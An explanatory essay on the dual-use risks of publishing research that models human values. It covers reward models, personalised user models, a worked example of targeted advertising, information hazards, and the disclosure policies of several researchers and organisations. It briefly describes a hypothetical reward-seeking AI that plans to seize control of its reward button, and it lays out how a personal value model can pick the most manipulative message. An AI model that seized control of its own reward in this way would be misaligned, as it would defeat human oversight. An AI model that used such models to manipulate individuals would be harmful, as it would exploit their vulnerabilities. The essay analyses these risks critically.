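# Publishing research on models of human values and motivation: full release, restricted release, omission or withholding

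## Value models and how they can be misused

A value model is a theory, dataset or trained system that represents what people want, value or are moved by, and that can be used to predict their choices. Psychologists, economists and advertisers built such models long before machine learning. AI researchers build them because an assistant needs some representation of what a person wants in order to serve that person well. An advertiser, an insurer or a secret police force can use the same representation for other purposes. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to release such work, in what form and to whom, and the answer depends a good deal on what the work consists of.

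### What value modelling produces

The most abstract output of this research is a theory of human motivation. Steven Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, for example, treats the innate drives behind compassion, spite and the desire for approval as roughly a reward function, which in reinforcement learning is the rule that scores what happens to a system and so shapes what it learns to pursue. A theory like this contains no facts about any particular person, and someone would have to turn it into software or measurements before it could predict anybody's choices.

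Preference models fitted to people's choices are closer to practical use, and companies that train chatbots rely on them. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, a model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the scoring model is called a reward model. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a single score for everybody describes an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% want caveats, training on the average favours directness, and the 40% get a chatbot that suits them badly. Gârbacea proposes learning each user's preferences, for instance with a reward model that has one part shared by all users and another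 specific to each. This would probably make assistants better, but it also changes what a misuser could do with the model, because a personalised reward model describes a particular person rather than an average.

Some datasets pair what individuals wrote or chose with their scores for traits and values such as anxiety, conscientiousness and attachment to tradition. Someone must train a model on such a dataset before it can be used for prediction, but privacy rules keep most records of this kind closed, so an open dataset saves its users a lot of trouble. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) link to both a dataset of this kind, covering 109 traits and values, and the system they trained on it.

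A trained system that predicts individuals' behaviour is the research output closest to practical use. When developers publish such a system, they mainly release its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's consent.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds a model of one person by watching their screen or reading their email. This "general user model" is a growing list of plain sentences about the user, each with a confidence attached. A language model writes the sentences from what it has just processed, retrieves related older ones, and revises them as evidence accumulates. From a wedding invitation on the screen, it infers with full confidence that the user has an invitation, and with a confidence of 0.4 that the user needs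 to buy or rent a suit.

Eighteen people let the system process their email and then judged the sentences it wrote about them. They marked 76% correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. The 76% is less impressive than it looks, because versions of the system with parts removed scored 73% and 74%, and Shaikh and colleagues say that producing an accurate sentence is too easy a test. A vague sentence about a person can easily be correct. In a later trial, the system ran on five people's computers for five days and scored 79%. Some of those sentences were specific, such as one saying that a participant was unhappy with their job, which the participant marked correct. The sample was small, and the participants were all acquaintances of the research team or acquaintances of those acquaintances. Still, the system needed only what ordinarily appears on a screen, without a questionnaire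 or special sensor.

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes what value models may develop into. A cognitive digital twin is a computational model of one person's mental states and dispositions. Its operator updates it from data and uses it to predict or simulate that person, or to act in their name. A film recommender is not one, since it usually models little besides taste in films. A chatbot with a long memory comes closer as it builds up a picture of its user's beliefs, emotional patterns and weak spots. Bonagiri and colleagues concede that the term is slightly speculative, and their two main cases are invented. In one, a clinic builds a twin of a depressed patient, Diego, so that his therapist can try out an approach on the model before using it with him.

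### One set of weights, two objectives

The arithmetic behind many preference models is short. Let u be a weighted sum of the things a person cares about:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x says how much of some good thing an offer contains, and each w says how much this person cares about it. The logistic formula turns the sum into a probability that the person accepts:

P(accept) = 1/(1 + e^−u)

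The probability is 50% when u is 0, approaches 100% as u rises, and approaches zero as u falls. To fit the model, a researcher collects choices the person has already made and adjusts the weights until the formula gives those choices a high probability. Reward models for chatbots commonly use the same formula, with the difference between two answers' scores in place of u.

Ruth, a hypothetical traveller, is looking for a holiday. A value model uses her past bookings to assign a weight of 1 to low price, 2 to time with her children and 1.5 to her colleagues' approval. Each offer gets a score between −1 and 1 on each of the three.

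| Offer | Cheapness (weight 1) | Time with children (weight 2) | Colleagues' approval (weight 1.5) | u | P(accept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| City break | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 85% |
| Resort, plain description | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Resort, advertisement about a discount | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Resort, advertisement about childhood passing quickly | −1 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 88% |

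An assistant working for Ruth compares the three holidays as they really are, finds that the cottage has the highest u, and recommends it. The resort's marketing department could use the same weights, but it has only one holiday to sell, the one that suits Ruth least, and it is free to choose what to tell her. A plain description gives u = 0.5 and a 62% chance of a sale. Talk of a discount makes the resort seem cheaper than it is and raises the chance to 73%. But the largest weight in the model is on family time, and an advertisement that plays on it raises the mark she would give the resort for family time from 0 to 0.75, even though the resort offers no more time with her children than before. This gives u = 2 and an 88% chance of a sale.

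Both uses have the same weights and formula but different objectives. The assistant looks for the holiday with the highest u, calculated from true marks, while the marketing department looks for the message most likely to produce a sale. Nobody could tell from the three weights which use they were meant for.

The example makes the model look somewhat more useful to both users than it is. The marketing department also needs to estimate how far each message shifts Ruth's beliefs about the resort, which it can't do from the weights alone. The assistant assumes that what Ruth tends to choose is good for her, though she might prefer to care less about her colleagues. Shaikh and colleagues describe this problem in their own system, where an accurate model of a user may help that user indulge in things that only seem helpful, such as cancelling meetings with an adviser to make time for ice cream.

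### Three routes to harm

Ruth's advertisement is an example of the most direct misuse, which is manipulating or profiling people. As Gârbacea explains, ordinary advertising has to appeal broadly, whereas a system with a model of one person's values and vulnerabilities can choose the argument, emotional appeal and framing that this person is least likely to resist. Over time, such a system could also shift the person's preferences in a profitable direction while appearing only to follow them. Profiling is even easier, because political views, health or financial status can often be inferred from preferences that look innocuous, and people who never disclosed this information have no occasion to object.

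Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "shadow twin" for a model of a person built without their knowledge or meaningful consent, from purchased data, workplace monitoring or platform logs. They argue that the same prediction that helps a therapist avoid shaming a patient could help a platform choose the message that best exploits him. An insurer might also use the model to predict whether he will keep to his treatment, and adjust his coverage. Contrary to the usual instinct in engineering, they conclude that a more accurate model of someone's vulnerabilities may be more dangerous if its holder has a reason to manipulate that person. Shaikh and colleagues also list persuasion, advertising and surveillance among the risks of their system. They recommend keeping such models on the user's own computer or personal infrastructure, and they foresee that third parties may train them without consent,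 but they still released their software as an open-source package.

These arguments are about how misuse could happen. Gârbacea and Bonagiri and colleagues reason about what a personal model makes possible. Shaikh and colleagues measured how accurate and useful their system was, but not how much more effective it would make a manipulator.

A second kind of misuse works through the AI system and affects everyone who uses it. A reward model represents the preferences of whoever supplied the judgments, and the training procedure does not check who that was. If a censorship office supplies them, the same method should produce a chatbot that fluently avoids what the office dislikes. An employer, a political party or a church could do the same. *Thorny Roses* (2023) reports a survey from spring 2022 in which language technology researchers named harms that could come from their own tasks. Respondents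 frequently mentioned manipulation, the oppression of marginalised groups, and surveillance by governments or companies, and some raised censorship. Most of them worked in Europe or North America, and the survey does not show how often these harms occur.

Even without a malicious user, work on value models may help people build AI that is more powerful, or that has bad motivations, before anyone knows how to make it safe. A capability externality is the unintended help that safety research gives to building more powerful AI. Charlie Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* takes RLHF as the standard case. Researchers worked on it for alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. It also turned out to be a good way to make AI do tasks that are hard to specify. Companies will pay for this, and the money may indirectly hasten superintelligent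 AI.

Steiner takes some comfort that most people who adopt the method want it for its original purpose, and that a method of giving AI its motives that is clever enough to make bad AI feasible is presumably clever enough to make good AI too. By bad AI he means AI whose motives go wrong, whoever builds it. He thinks the danger is lower but still there, because anything that raises the economic value of large models and of systems that plan in the real world can make bad AI feasible too early. His example is a system that gets its reward when a human presses a button. It does the tasks the human wants until it is clever enough to make plans to take control of the button. A published theory of human drives might carry the same risk if engineers copied the part that makes a system effective and left out the part that makes it care about anyone.

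### Dual use and information hazards

Research is dual use when the same result can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The term comes from export control, as *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) explains, and European Union law still applies it to items with both civil and military uses. That definition works for centrifuges but would not cover an insurer with a model of Diego, so the broader sense is the one that matters for value models. *Thorny Roses* narrows the term differently, to the intentional and malicious reuse of work whose makers meant no harm. This includes the resort and the censor but excludes a company that hastens dangerous AI by accident.

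People who work on AI alignment use the word in several ways at once, and Steiner separates three.

- A technology may have two uses all by itself, as nuclear technology can produce either electricity or bombs. Ruth's three weights are dual use in this way.
- Work may advance both alignment and capabilities, meaning what AI systems are able to do at all. RLHF is an example, whether or not any user means harm.
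- A technology may be an important prerequisite of both good and bad later technologies. Steiner pictures research as a tree in which each discovery unlocks others. He calls a technology good if having it for free would improve the chances that humanity reaches well-motivated superintelligent AI before the other kind, and bad if it would harm them.

The definition by prerequisites is the hardest to apply, because the answer depends on what everybody else is doing. A finding may be harmless while nobody can build on it and dangerous some years later. The definitions can also give different results for the same research. A theory of social drives cannot manipulate anyone as it stands and may do little for present products, but it could be a prerequisite both for AI that cares about people and for AI that only understands them. The reverse is likely for a dataset of personality scores, which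 has obvious immediate misuses but may have little long-run effect on superintelligence.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the concept, which covers both information that does harm directly and information that enables someone to do harm. The paper's typology distinguishes the hazards of sharing specific data, sharing a general idea, which can create a risk even without a detailed specification, and drawing attention to something already known. All three occur with value models. A file of weights or personal records is hazardous data, "fit a model to each user and search for the message that works" is a hazardous idea, and a paper that prominently warns about a neglected way to exploit an open dataset draws attention to it.

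### The researcher's options

Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, defines the problem as a trade-off in which any option that makes the good use of a result more likely also makes the bad use more likely, and it is unclear which option is right. Douglas points out that scientists who see only a choice between publishing in full and not publishing at all usually have other options, such as publishing parts of the work or restricting who receives it. Each of these may still give up some of the benefit along with some of the risk. Many researchers never reach this choice. In the survey that *Thorny Roses* reports, 77% of respondents thought dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but the most common approach to prevention, taken by nearly a third, was to do nothing.

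For a value model the options are these, and a researcher can combine several of them:

- Full publication puts the theory, method, data, code and weights where anyone can use them.
- Withholding keeps the result private, or stops the work before there is a result to keep.
- Restricted release gives the result, dataset or model only to vetted people, or lets others use it only through a service that the developer controls.
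- Staged release publishes the work in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse.
- Omission publishes the finding or method without the applications or operational details that would help a misuser most.
- Consultation puts the decision before other people, such as colleagues, security specialists or a review board, while it is still possible to change it.

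## The case for publishing in full

Scientists publish by default, and defenders of full publication for models of human values usually argue that sensitive work needs openness more than other work. Outsiders can find the errors in such a model only if they can see the theory, the data and the code. They also can't build protections against a technique they have never heard of. The people these models describe have an interest in knowing what companies and governments can infer about them. Withholding a result may also fail to keep it from a large firm, which could reach the same result with its own data and specialists and keep it secret.

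The history of anonymised data shows how publishing research on weaknesses can lead to better protection. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how owners of sensitive datasets, including Netflix viewing histories and students' records, once thought the available anonymisation techniques made it acceptable to post the data online. Researchers then identified people in such data. Critics had voiced doubts well before, but the owners took the danger seriously only after working attacks were described in public. Research in the same field also produced a better protection, differential privacy, which limits how much any published statistic can depend on one person's record. Adding or removing that person's record can change the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where whoever runs the system chooses ε. With ε at 0.1, the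 factor is about 1.1, so one answer reveals very little about whether that person is in the data.

Hall and colleagues observe that AI companies are comparatively absent from calls for transparency. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage work that would expose the tools' flaws. If academics also withheld their work on value models, much of the knowledge would remain with the companies that profit from it.

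### Byrnes's argument for publishing a theory of social instincts

A reader online asked Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, whether he would publish everything he worked out in his theory of human social drives, or whether that would raise s-risks (risks of suffering on a very large scale) or help people build socially capable AI. Byrnes expected to publish, and his argument has three premises.

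The first is that a reward function determines what an agent wants and has little to do with how able it is. Byrnes treats learning in the brain as roughly model-based reinforcement learning, in which the learner builds a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan for reward. Knowing how the brain builds and updates that model, and how it estimates future reward, would help someone build more powerful AI, but knowing what the brain rewards mostly would not. *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes's later appeal for more researchers to take up the subject, illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. If it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it becomes steadily better at winning Othello. If the signs are swapped, the same learning algorithm makes it steadily better at losing.

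The second premise is that an agent can handle people skilfully without sharing their instincts. Byrnes's example, which he admits is simplified, is the high-functioning sociopath, who lacks normal social instincts but can still be more socially adept than other people. A mechanic who understands an engine can make it do what he wants without resembling it, and a clever AI could understand a human in the same way. So giving an AI social instincts would not give it any social competence it couldn't get otherwise.

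Byrnes's third premise is that if nobody works the instincts out, future programmers will still do some fairly obvious things that give their AI motives with a vague, distorted relationship to human values. He mostly disagrees with the many people who expect such an AI to end up with motives that have nothing to do with ours, such as a wish to make as many paperclips as possible. Since he thinks programmers will do these things whether or not he publishes, he would rather they had tools that gave them more understanding and control.

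Motives are clearly separate from ability in AlphaZero, but this is less certain in brains. Byrnes makes an exception for curiosity, which is part of the reward function and probably helps an agent learn. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, goes further, suggesting that evolution probably built many specific training signals into the brain, which might help different parts of the cortex learn just what an animal needs. If that is right, some discoveries about rewards could make AI more capable. Byrnes doesn't think discoveries about social instincts would do so, because he expects powerful AI to be possible with or without those instincts.

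The comparison with sociopaths shows that an agent can manipulate people without having social instincts, but a manipulator would use a published theory to understand its targets. This hardly matters for a sketch of circuits deep in the brain, since a fraudster would probably learn more from a month working in telephone sales. It would matter a great deal for a trained model that predicts what a named person will fall for. Byrnes's argument therefore doesn't extend from his theory to personal datasets and model weights.

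### The half-correct copy

The reader then objected that somebody might believe the published reward function was all they needed and build it carelessly into an AI, after which "we're all living in super-hell". The reader admitted that this was an exaggeration, but a half-correct copy of human motives could still be worse than none. An AI that cares about people in a warped way might have a reason to keep them alive and suffering, whereas an indifferent AI has no particular reason to do so.

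Byrnes's later writing illustrates the worry, although he doesn't make the connection himself. In *Social drives 1* he proposes that one brain circuit produces both compassion and spite, depending on an innate setting that marks the other person as a friend, whose suffering feels bad, or an enemy, whose suffering feels good. An engineer who copied the circuit but got that setting wrong would build something that enjoys others' suffering, much as swapped signs make AlphaZero expert at losing. Even with the right setting, sympathy can go wrong. Byrnes thinks it gives us some motive to slip a perfect antidepressant, if one existed, into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes, but that a separate drive for other people's approval usually outweighs it. An AI with only the sympathy would lack that restraint.

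Byrnes answered the objection with his third premise. If AI motives are going to be a distorted version of ours anyway, a better theory should mean less distortion. The strength of this reply depends on how likely human-like motives are without publication. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance that advanced AI gets roughly human-like motives without publication, and that publication raises this to 90% because more people try. Publication then lowers the overall risk of a horribly botched copy if it makes each attempt more than a ninth less likely to go wrong, which a decent theory might well achieve. Now suppose the chance is only 10% without publication, as people who expect AI to pursue alien goals like making paperclips might think, and 50% with it. Each attempt would have to become less than a fifth as likely to go wrong, which would require a very good theory.

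Byrnes called the full weighing of the arguments a long story, with considerations on both sides that are hard to quantify, and said that reasonable people could disagree. He had only sketchy notes on it, which he offered to email, so his public answer gives his conclusion and main reason but omits most of the weighing.

He also allowed one exception. He thought there was a small chance that nobody could properly explain some aspect of the social instincts without detailing how the brain's learning algorithm works. Publishing those details could bring powerful AI sooner, so in that case he would leave them out and publish as much of the rest as he could. This fits his view in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, an essay on mapping the connections between neurons, where he hopes that researchers will reverse-engineer the cortex later rather than sooner.

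The line between reward and learning is somewhat blurred. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that genes can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not for having good reason to believe that one is nearby. If the detector were the only source of punishment, closing your eyes would make you feel better. He proposes that a learned predictor comes before the reward signal and generalises from the spider you see to the one you suspect, as sympathy extends from a friend in the room to a friend far away. Explaining the social reward function therefore requires describing at least one piece of learning machinery. Byrnes evidently judged this much safe to publish, since *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which reached its third public version in May 2026, discusses supervised learning in the amygdala and how the brainstem adjusts the rate of learning.

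### Publishing as a warning

Byrnes wants to publish because programmers could use his results, whereas Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a result they hoped nobody would use. In 2017 they reported that a computer could infer from photographs whether someone was gay. They took over 35,000 pictures from a dating site whose users had stated their orientation. A facial recognition network, built to match pictures of the same person, turned each face into a list of numbers, and they trained a classifier on those numbers. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, the classifier identified the gay man 91% of the time. For women, it was right 83% of the time. With one photograph per person, its accuracy was 81% for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges, according to the abstract as quoted in pzwiki's *Deep Neural Networks can detect sexual orientation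 from faces*.

Picking out the gay man in a pair is easier than finding gay men in a crowd where most men are straight. Kosinski and Wang work through an example with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, in *Author Note*, a public reply to their critics last updated in March 2022.

| Men selected | Gay | Straight | Share who are gay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 7 | 93 | 7% |
| 100 with the highest scores | 47 | 53 | 47% |
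| 30 with the highest scores | 23 | 7 | 77% |
| 10 with the highest scores | 9 | 1 | 90% |

If police arrested the 100 men with the highest scores, most of those arrested would be straight, and the police would still miss 23 of the 70 gay men. These errors are little reassurance in a country where people can be punished on suspicion alone.

Kosinski and Wang say that their results disturbed them and that they spent a long time deciding whether to publish. They say they went ahead because governments and companies were already using tools meant to infer intimate traits from faces, and had billions of photographs to use them on, while the people at risk didn't know. They argue that publication would let lawmakers and gay people take precautions, and would give attackers no advantage because the tools, pictures and methods were already public. They also claim as a precedent that Facebook stopped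 showing users' Likes publicly by default within weeks of Kosinski's 2013 paper on what Likes reveal.

Much of the criticism concerned what the classifier had detected. Kosinski and Wang thought it had partly detected bone structure, such as narrower jaws in gay men, which they noted fits a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, a re-analysis, points to more superficial differences in the study's average faces. The average straight woman, for instance, appears to be wearing eyeshadow. Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation* summarises the re-analysis as showing that a handful of yes/no questions about how people present themselves did almost as well as the software.

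Kosinski and Wang reply that they removed the backgrounds, that the classifier did about as well on a separate set of Facebook pictures, and that it was over 70% accurate for men and over 60% for women using only the outline of the face. They count two later studies as successful replications, including *A Replication Study* (2019), a master's thesis by Leuner that used an independent dataset. They also say that why the classifier works makes little difference to the victim. Even if it relied entirely on grooming, people make many grooming choices unconsciously, and hiding them might require changing how they live.

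They seem right on that last point, but the re-analysis weakens the warning in another way. If a few questions about appearance predict orientation nearly as well as the neural network, the network added little, and the re-analysis concludes that the worry has more to do with mass surveillance than with AI. This supports Kosinski and Wang's claim that they gave attackers nothing, but weakens their claim to have uncovered a new danger. The study also doesn't show how well the method works on the people most at risk, those who hide their orientation. Its dating-site photographs came from openly gay and straight users, which Kosinski and Wang call a serious limitation, and all the participants were white Americans.

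Kosinski and Wang's reasons for publishing also have gaps. They say that technology companies and government agencies already knew what the software could do. But they also warn that hackers, foreign intelligence services and startups with little to lose will ignore privacy rules, and they don't show that all of these groups had the idea before the paper appeared. The precautions are weak too. They think that even the best laws and technology can't guarantee privacy, and that the safety of gay people depends on human rights and tolerance. That is a good reason to work for tolerance, but it offers little immediate protection to a man whose government punishes homosexuality with death.

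Openness made the science easier to check. Wang and Kosinski released anonymised data and their analysis code, critics could examine the published faces, and Leuner could repeat the work. Because Leuner used different pictures, that replication depended more on the description of the method than on the original data.

### Security by obscurity

Kosinski and Wang's argument that the people to worry about already know has a long history in computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon later wrote that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. Security researchers criticize reliance on a secret design as "security by obscurity".

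Hall and colleagues concede that keeping a well-built system's design secret makes it harder to attack, because an attacker must first work out how the system works. But a system that relies on secrecy is protected only until an attacker finds a flaw independently, and secrecy shuts out the people who would have reported that flaw. Many companies now pay outsiders to find bugs, and the American standards agency NIST runs open competitions in which every proposed cryptographic design must be public. Published attacks also teach other designers what to avoid.

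Security researchers apply the principle with some restraint, usually telling a system's maker about a flaw privately and publishing after a delay that leaves time for a repair. Hall and colleagues, citing the security writer Bruce Schneier, note that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly. If nobody examines a published value model, publishing it carries the risk without much of the benefit.

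Most of the security community has defended research on tools that criminals can also use, such as encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor, because the function that hides a criminal also protects a dissident. This defence fits value models less well, because a value model exposes the person it describes, who may not be the person using it.

### When the weakness is in people

Kerckhoffs's rule works because a cipher's users keep only the key secret and can change it if someone steals it. But Ruth, the traveller with the three weights, can't replace her priorities once a resort knows that appeals to time with her children work on her.

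Part of the argument still applies to Ruth, because her weakness exists whether or not a researcher describes it, and salespeople found many human weaknesses without machine learning. Repair is harder. Nobody can simply remove the weakness, but a platform can collect less information about her, a law can forbid some kinds of targeting, and she can learn to recognise a trick. Facebook's change to Likes was a repair of this kind, if Kosinski and Wang are right about what caused it. It removed one source of information about users but left them as easy to influence as before.

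The custom of telling a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it doesn't transfer to people either, because there is no developer to notify and no date by which a fix will be ready. Hall and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in AI. When a model has memorised private data, it is unclear whether researchers should tell the developer, the data's owner or the people it describes, and the interests of the three may conflict.

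Hall and colleagues see important benefits in disclosure, because nobody can fully examine a system for bias while its objective is hidden. But publication can make a value model less useful for its purpose. If resorts know exactly how Ruth's assistant scores holidays, they will write their descriptions to score well. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security, where publishing a design doesn't make the system less useful.

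Sam Marks, drawing on Jeff Kaufman, has suggested that AI may have more in common with biosecurity than with computer security because vulnerabilities in both AI and biology are hard to fix. The comparison seems apt for value models. Biosecurity specialists can't quickly patch the human body, and they are generally more guarded than computer security specialists about what they publish.

Full publication is hardest to justify for records of individuals. The attacks on anonymised data improved companies' and researchers' later practices, but nobody could take back the data already online. A researcher who releases people's trait scores today has to rely on anonymisation, and according to Hall and colleagues, no technique has yet provided perfect anonymity under researchers' scrutiny.

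## The case for withholding

Researchers cannot recall a dataset or a set of weights once others have copied it, but they can still publish withheld work later. Supporters of withholding add that one more paper on human values brings its author some credit and advances the field modestly, but in the worst case it might contribute to mass manipulation or an AI catastrophe.

Suppose the ordinary benefit of a paper counts as 1 and the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000,000. Publication then does harm on average if it raises the chance of the catastrophe by more than one in a million, and nobody can rule out so small an increase. But withholding the paper can also make the catastrophe more likely, if the paper would help people build safer AI. If that help lowers the chance by two in a million and misuse raises it by one in a million, publishing is better however large the loss is. The size of the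 worst outcome is therefore a good reason to ignore the author's career, but it can't settle whether to publish a safety paper. It is a stronger reason to withhold something like a file of personality scores, which could help a government persecute people and is unlikely to prevent any disaster.

Secrecy can also outlast the reasons for it. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* describes how an organisation's early successes can justify keeping its work secret, and how the same secrecy can later hide its decline. It concludes that secrecy should be a rare, short-term measure.

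Another argument for withholding is that far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* puts the numbers at very roughly 300,000 and 300. If a finding is equally useful to both groups, most of the people who can use it work on capabilities. One strongly worded online essay concluded that researchers should share even their ideas about AI only in private, with people they trust.

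A commenter replied that the imbalance favours publishing. If there are ten times as many capabilities researchers, and safety researchers are about as good, then moving every safety researcher into capabilities work would speed it up by only about 10%, while ceasing to publish safety research might slow safety work by half. Both figures are assumptions, and the reply fails if safety researchers are unusually good at finding ideas that make AI useful. RLHF, the training method behind modern chatbots, is a possible example of such an idea, though the commenter disputed it. The imbalance is probably worse for manipulation, because advertisers, political campaigns and fraudsters easily outnumber the people who study how to protect anyone from personalised persuasion.

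### Values that are nearly right

The reader who questioned Byrnes worried that a half-correct copy of human motives could be worse than none. One reason is that an AI that wanted only paperclips would be unlikely to create minds that suffer, since they are a very specific arrangement of matter. An AI built around human concerns, however, has to represent suffering to avoid it, and a small mistake could make it pursue suffering instead.

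Something like this happened on a small scale in 2019, when researchers at OpenAI were training a version of the language model GPT-2 on human ratings and a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward. The model was then rewarded for text that people would rate poorly. Raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write little else.

In an online exchange about s-risks, an AI safety researcher compared giving an AI the right values to throwing a dart at a dartboard. The bullseye is an AI with the values we want. Some other parts of the board are terrible because an AI that lands there cares about people in a warped way. A dart that misses the board is the paperclip AI, which may well kill everyone but scores zero for suffering.

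A simple model shows why better aim isn't always safer. The bullseye has a radius of 1, the board has a radius of 3, and a near miss is any throw that hits the board outside the bullseye. If the thrower's horizontal and vertical errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chance of landing within a distance r of the centre is 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²).

| Typical error (σ) | Bullseye | Near miss | Off the board |
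|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 5% | 34% | 61% |
| 1 | 39% | 60% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 14% | 0% |

As aim improves, near misses first become more common, peaking at about 68% when σ is roughly 1.35, and then become rarer. So whether a paper on human values reduces the risk of a near miss depends on how good the aim already is.

The safety researcher thought that programmers would want their AI to have a human-like notion of suffering, and would probably succeed without help from safety research. Another participant doubted that more accurate alignment would help even then, because an AI with nearly human values carries some risks of its own. A sign error could make it pursue the opposite of those values. A hostile AI could also blackmail it by threatening to cause suffering, which would not work on an AI indifferent to suffering. The safety researcher accepted that an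 AI with a full set of human values would carry both risks, but still expected alignment research to reduce s-risks overall.

The safety researcher is probably right about where the dart will land. Chatbots learn from human writing and human ratings and already represent pain and cruelty well enough to write about them fluently, so withholding one more theory of motivation would do little to keep future AI ignorant of suffering. The near-miss argument is more convincing as advice to developers, who could build systems for limited tasks instead of copying the whole of human values. It also supports publishing some work, such as methods for detecting a reversed sign, and has little bearing on a dataset of people's holiday bookings.

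### When nobody can estimate the sign

The same critic also argued that nobody can tell whether publishing value-learning research, which teaches AI to infer what people want, does good or harm on balance. Philosophers call this complex cluelessness. There are substantial reasons on each side and no agreed way to weigh them, unlike with a coin toss. A paper might make extinction less likely and a near miss more likely. If reasonable estimates of its effect on overall risk run from a 3-point reduction to a 2-point increase, finding another benefit worth a tenth of a point shifts the range to between −3.1 and +1.9, and it remains just as unclear whether the paper lowers or raises risk.

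The safety researcher answered with an analogy to a board game. If one team studies the rules for an hour while the other watches television, the first team is the better bet, even though it can't be sure its plans are any good. This is a good argument for doing research but not for publishing it, since the first team can keep its plans to itself. The critic conceded in reply that unpublished research is mostly harmless.

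A better approach was to consider publications one at a time. The safety researcher and the critic agreed that an analysis of what happens when a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI's memory would be safe to publish. The researcher thought most technical work is as safe as that, while the critic thought very little is.

Even if the critic is right about that, cluelessness about whether publishing or withholding is better doesn't by itself favour withholding. The reason to withhold is that it is easier to reverse than publishing, which matters mainly when the researcher expects to learn something while waiting. The critic responded by looking at portfolios of projects and ways of hedging between risks.

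### MIRI's nondisclosure by default

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, adopted a policy of keeping most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety (*2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*). Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction to the risks of openness that Axios had yet seen.

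MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to align AI, and couldn't predict what else its answers might make possible. It said its insights might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound, but doesn't make computers any faster. In that case, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. But they might instead be like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but gave rise to machine learning. Publishing them might then help people build dangerous AI, and it could take years to find out. MIRI therefore wanted to delay releases, possibly for a very long time.

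MIRI also thought secrecy made its researchers more creative. They had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and at closed retreats they reported thinking more freely. These reports are weak evidence because they came from people who had chosen to work this way, but the benefit doesn't depend on the ideas being dangerous. MIRI expected substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from outsiders and more difficulty recruiting staff and raising money.

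Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director Nate Soares wrote that the closed research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and he didn't blame secrecy. Outsiders could hardly tell which it was without seeing the work. Nobody can say whether the policy prevented any harm either, because nobody can observe what would have happened if MIRI had published the results.

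Most of MIRI's other research was still closed at that point, although it had published some mathematical work. By its 2024 strategy update, MIRI had become so pessimistic about solving alignment in time that it expected to put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had stopped trying to explain its technical ideas but now wanted as many people as possible to hear its warnings about AI. These two policies are consistent, because nobody can learn how to build AI from a warning that it is dangerous.

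### Conjecture's rules for keeping secrets

Conjecture, an AI safety company, made its own rules public in 2022. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* sorts projects into three levels.

| Level | Who may know | How it becomes more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | All members and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and another organisation | All members agree, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
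| Public | Anyone | Already open, and Conjecture assumes that this is permanent |

Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. He and each project's leader chose its level of secrecy together. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to give a reason if he refused. Members could object to giving another person access, but he made the final decision. Anyone who leaked information on purpose, including senior managers, would lose their job.

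Conjecture justified the lists with arithmetic. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each it drops to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. At 95%, a group can have no more than 13 people if it is to have at least an even chance of keeping the secrets. The calculation assumes that people's lapses are independent, which may be wrong in a company where careless habits can spread.

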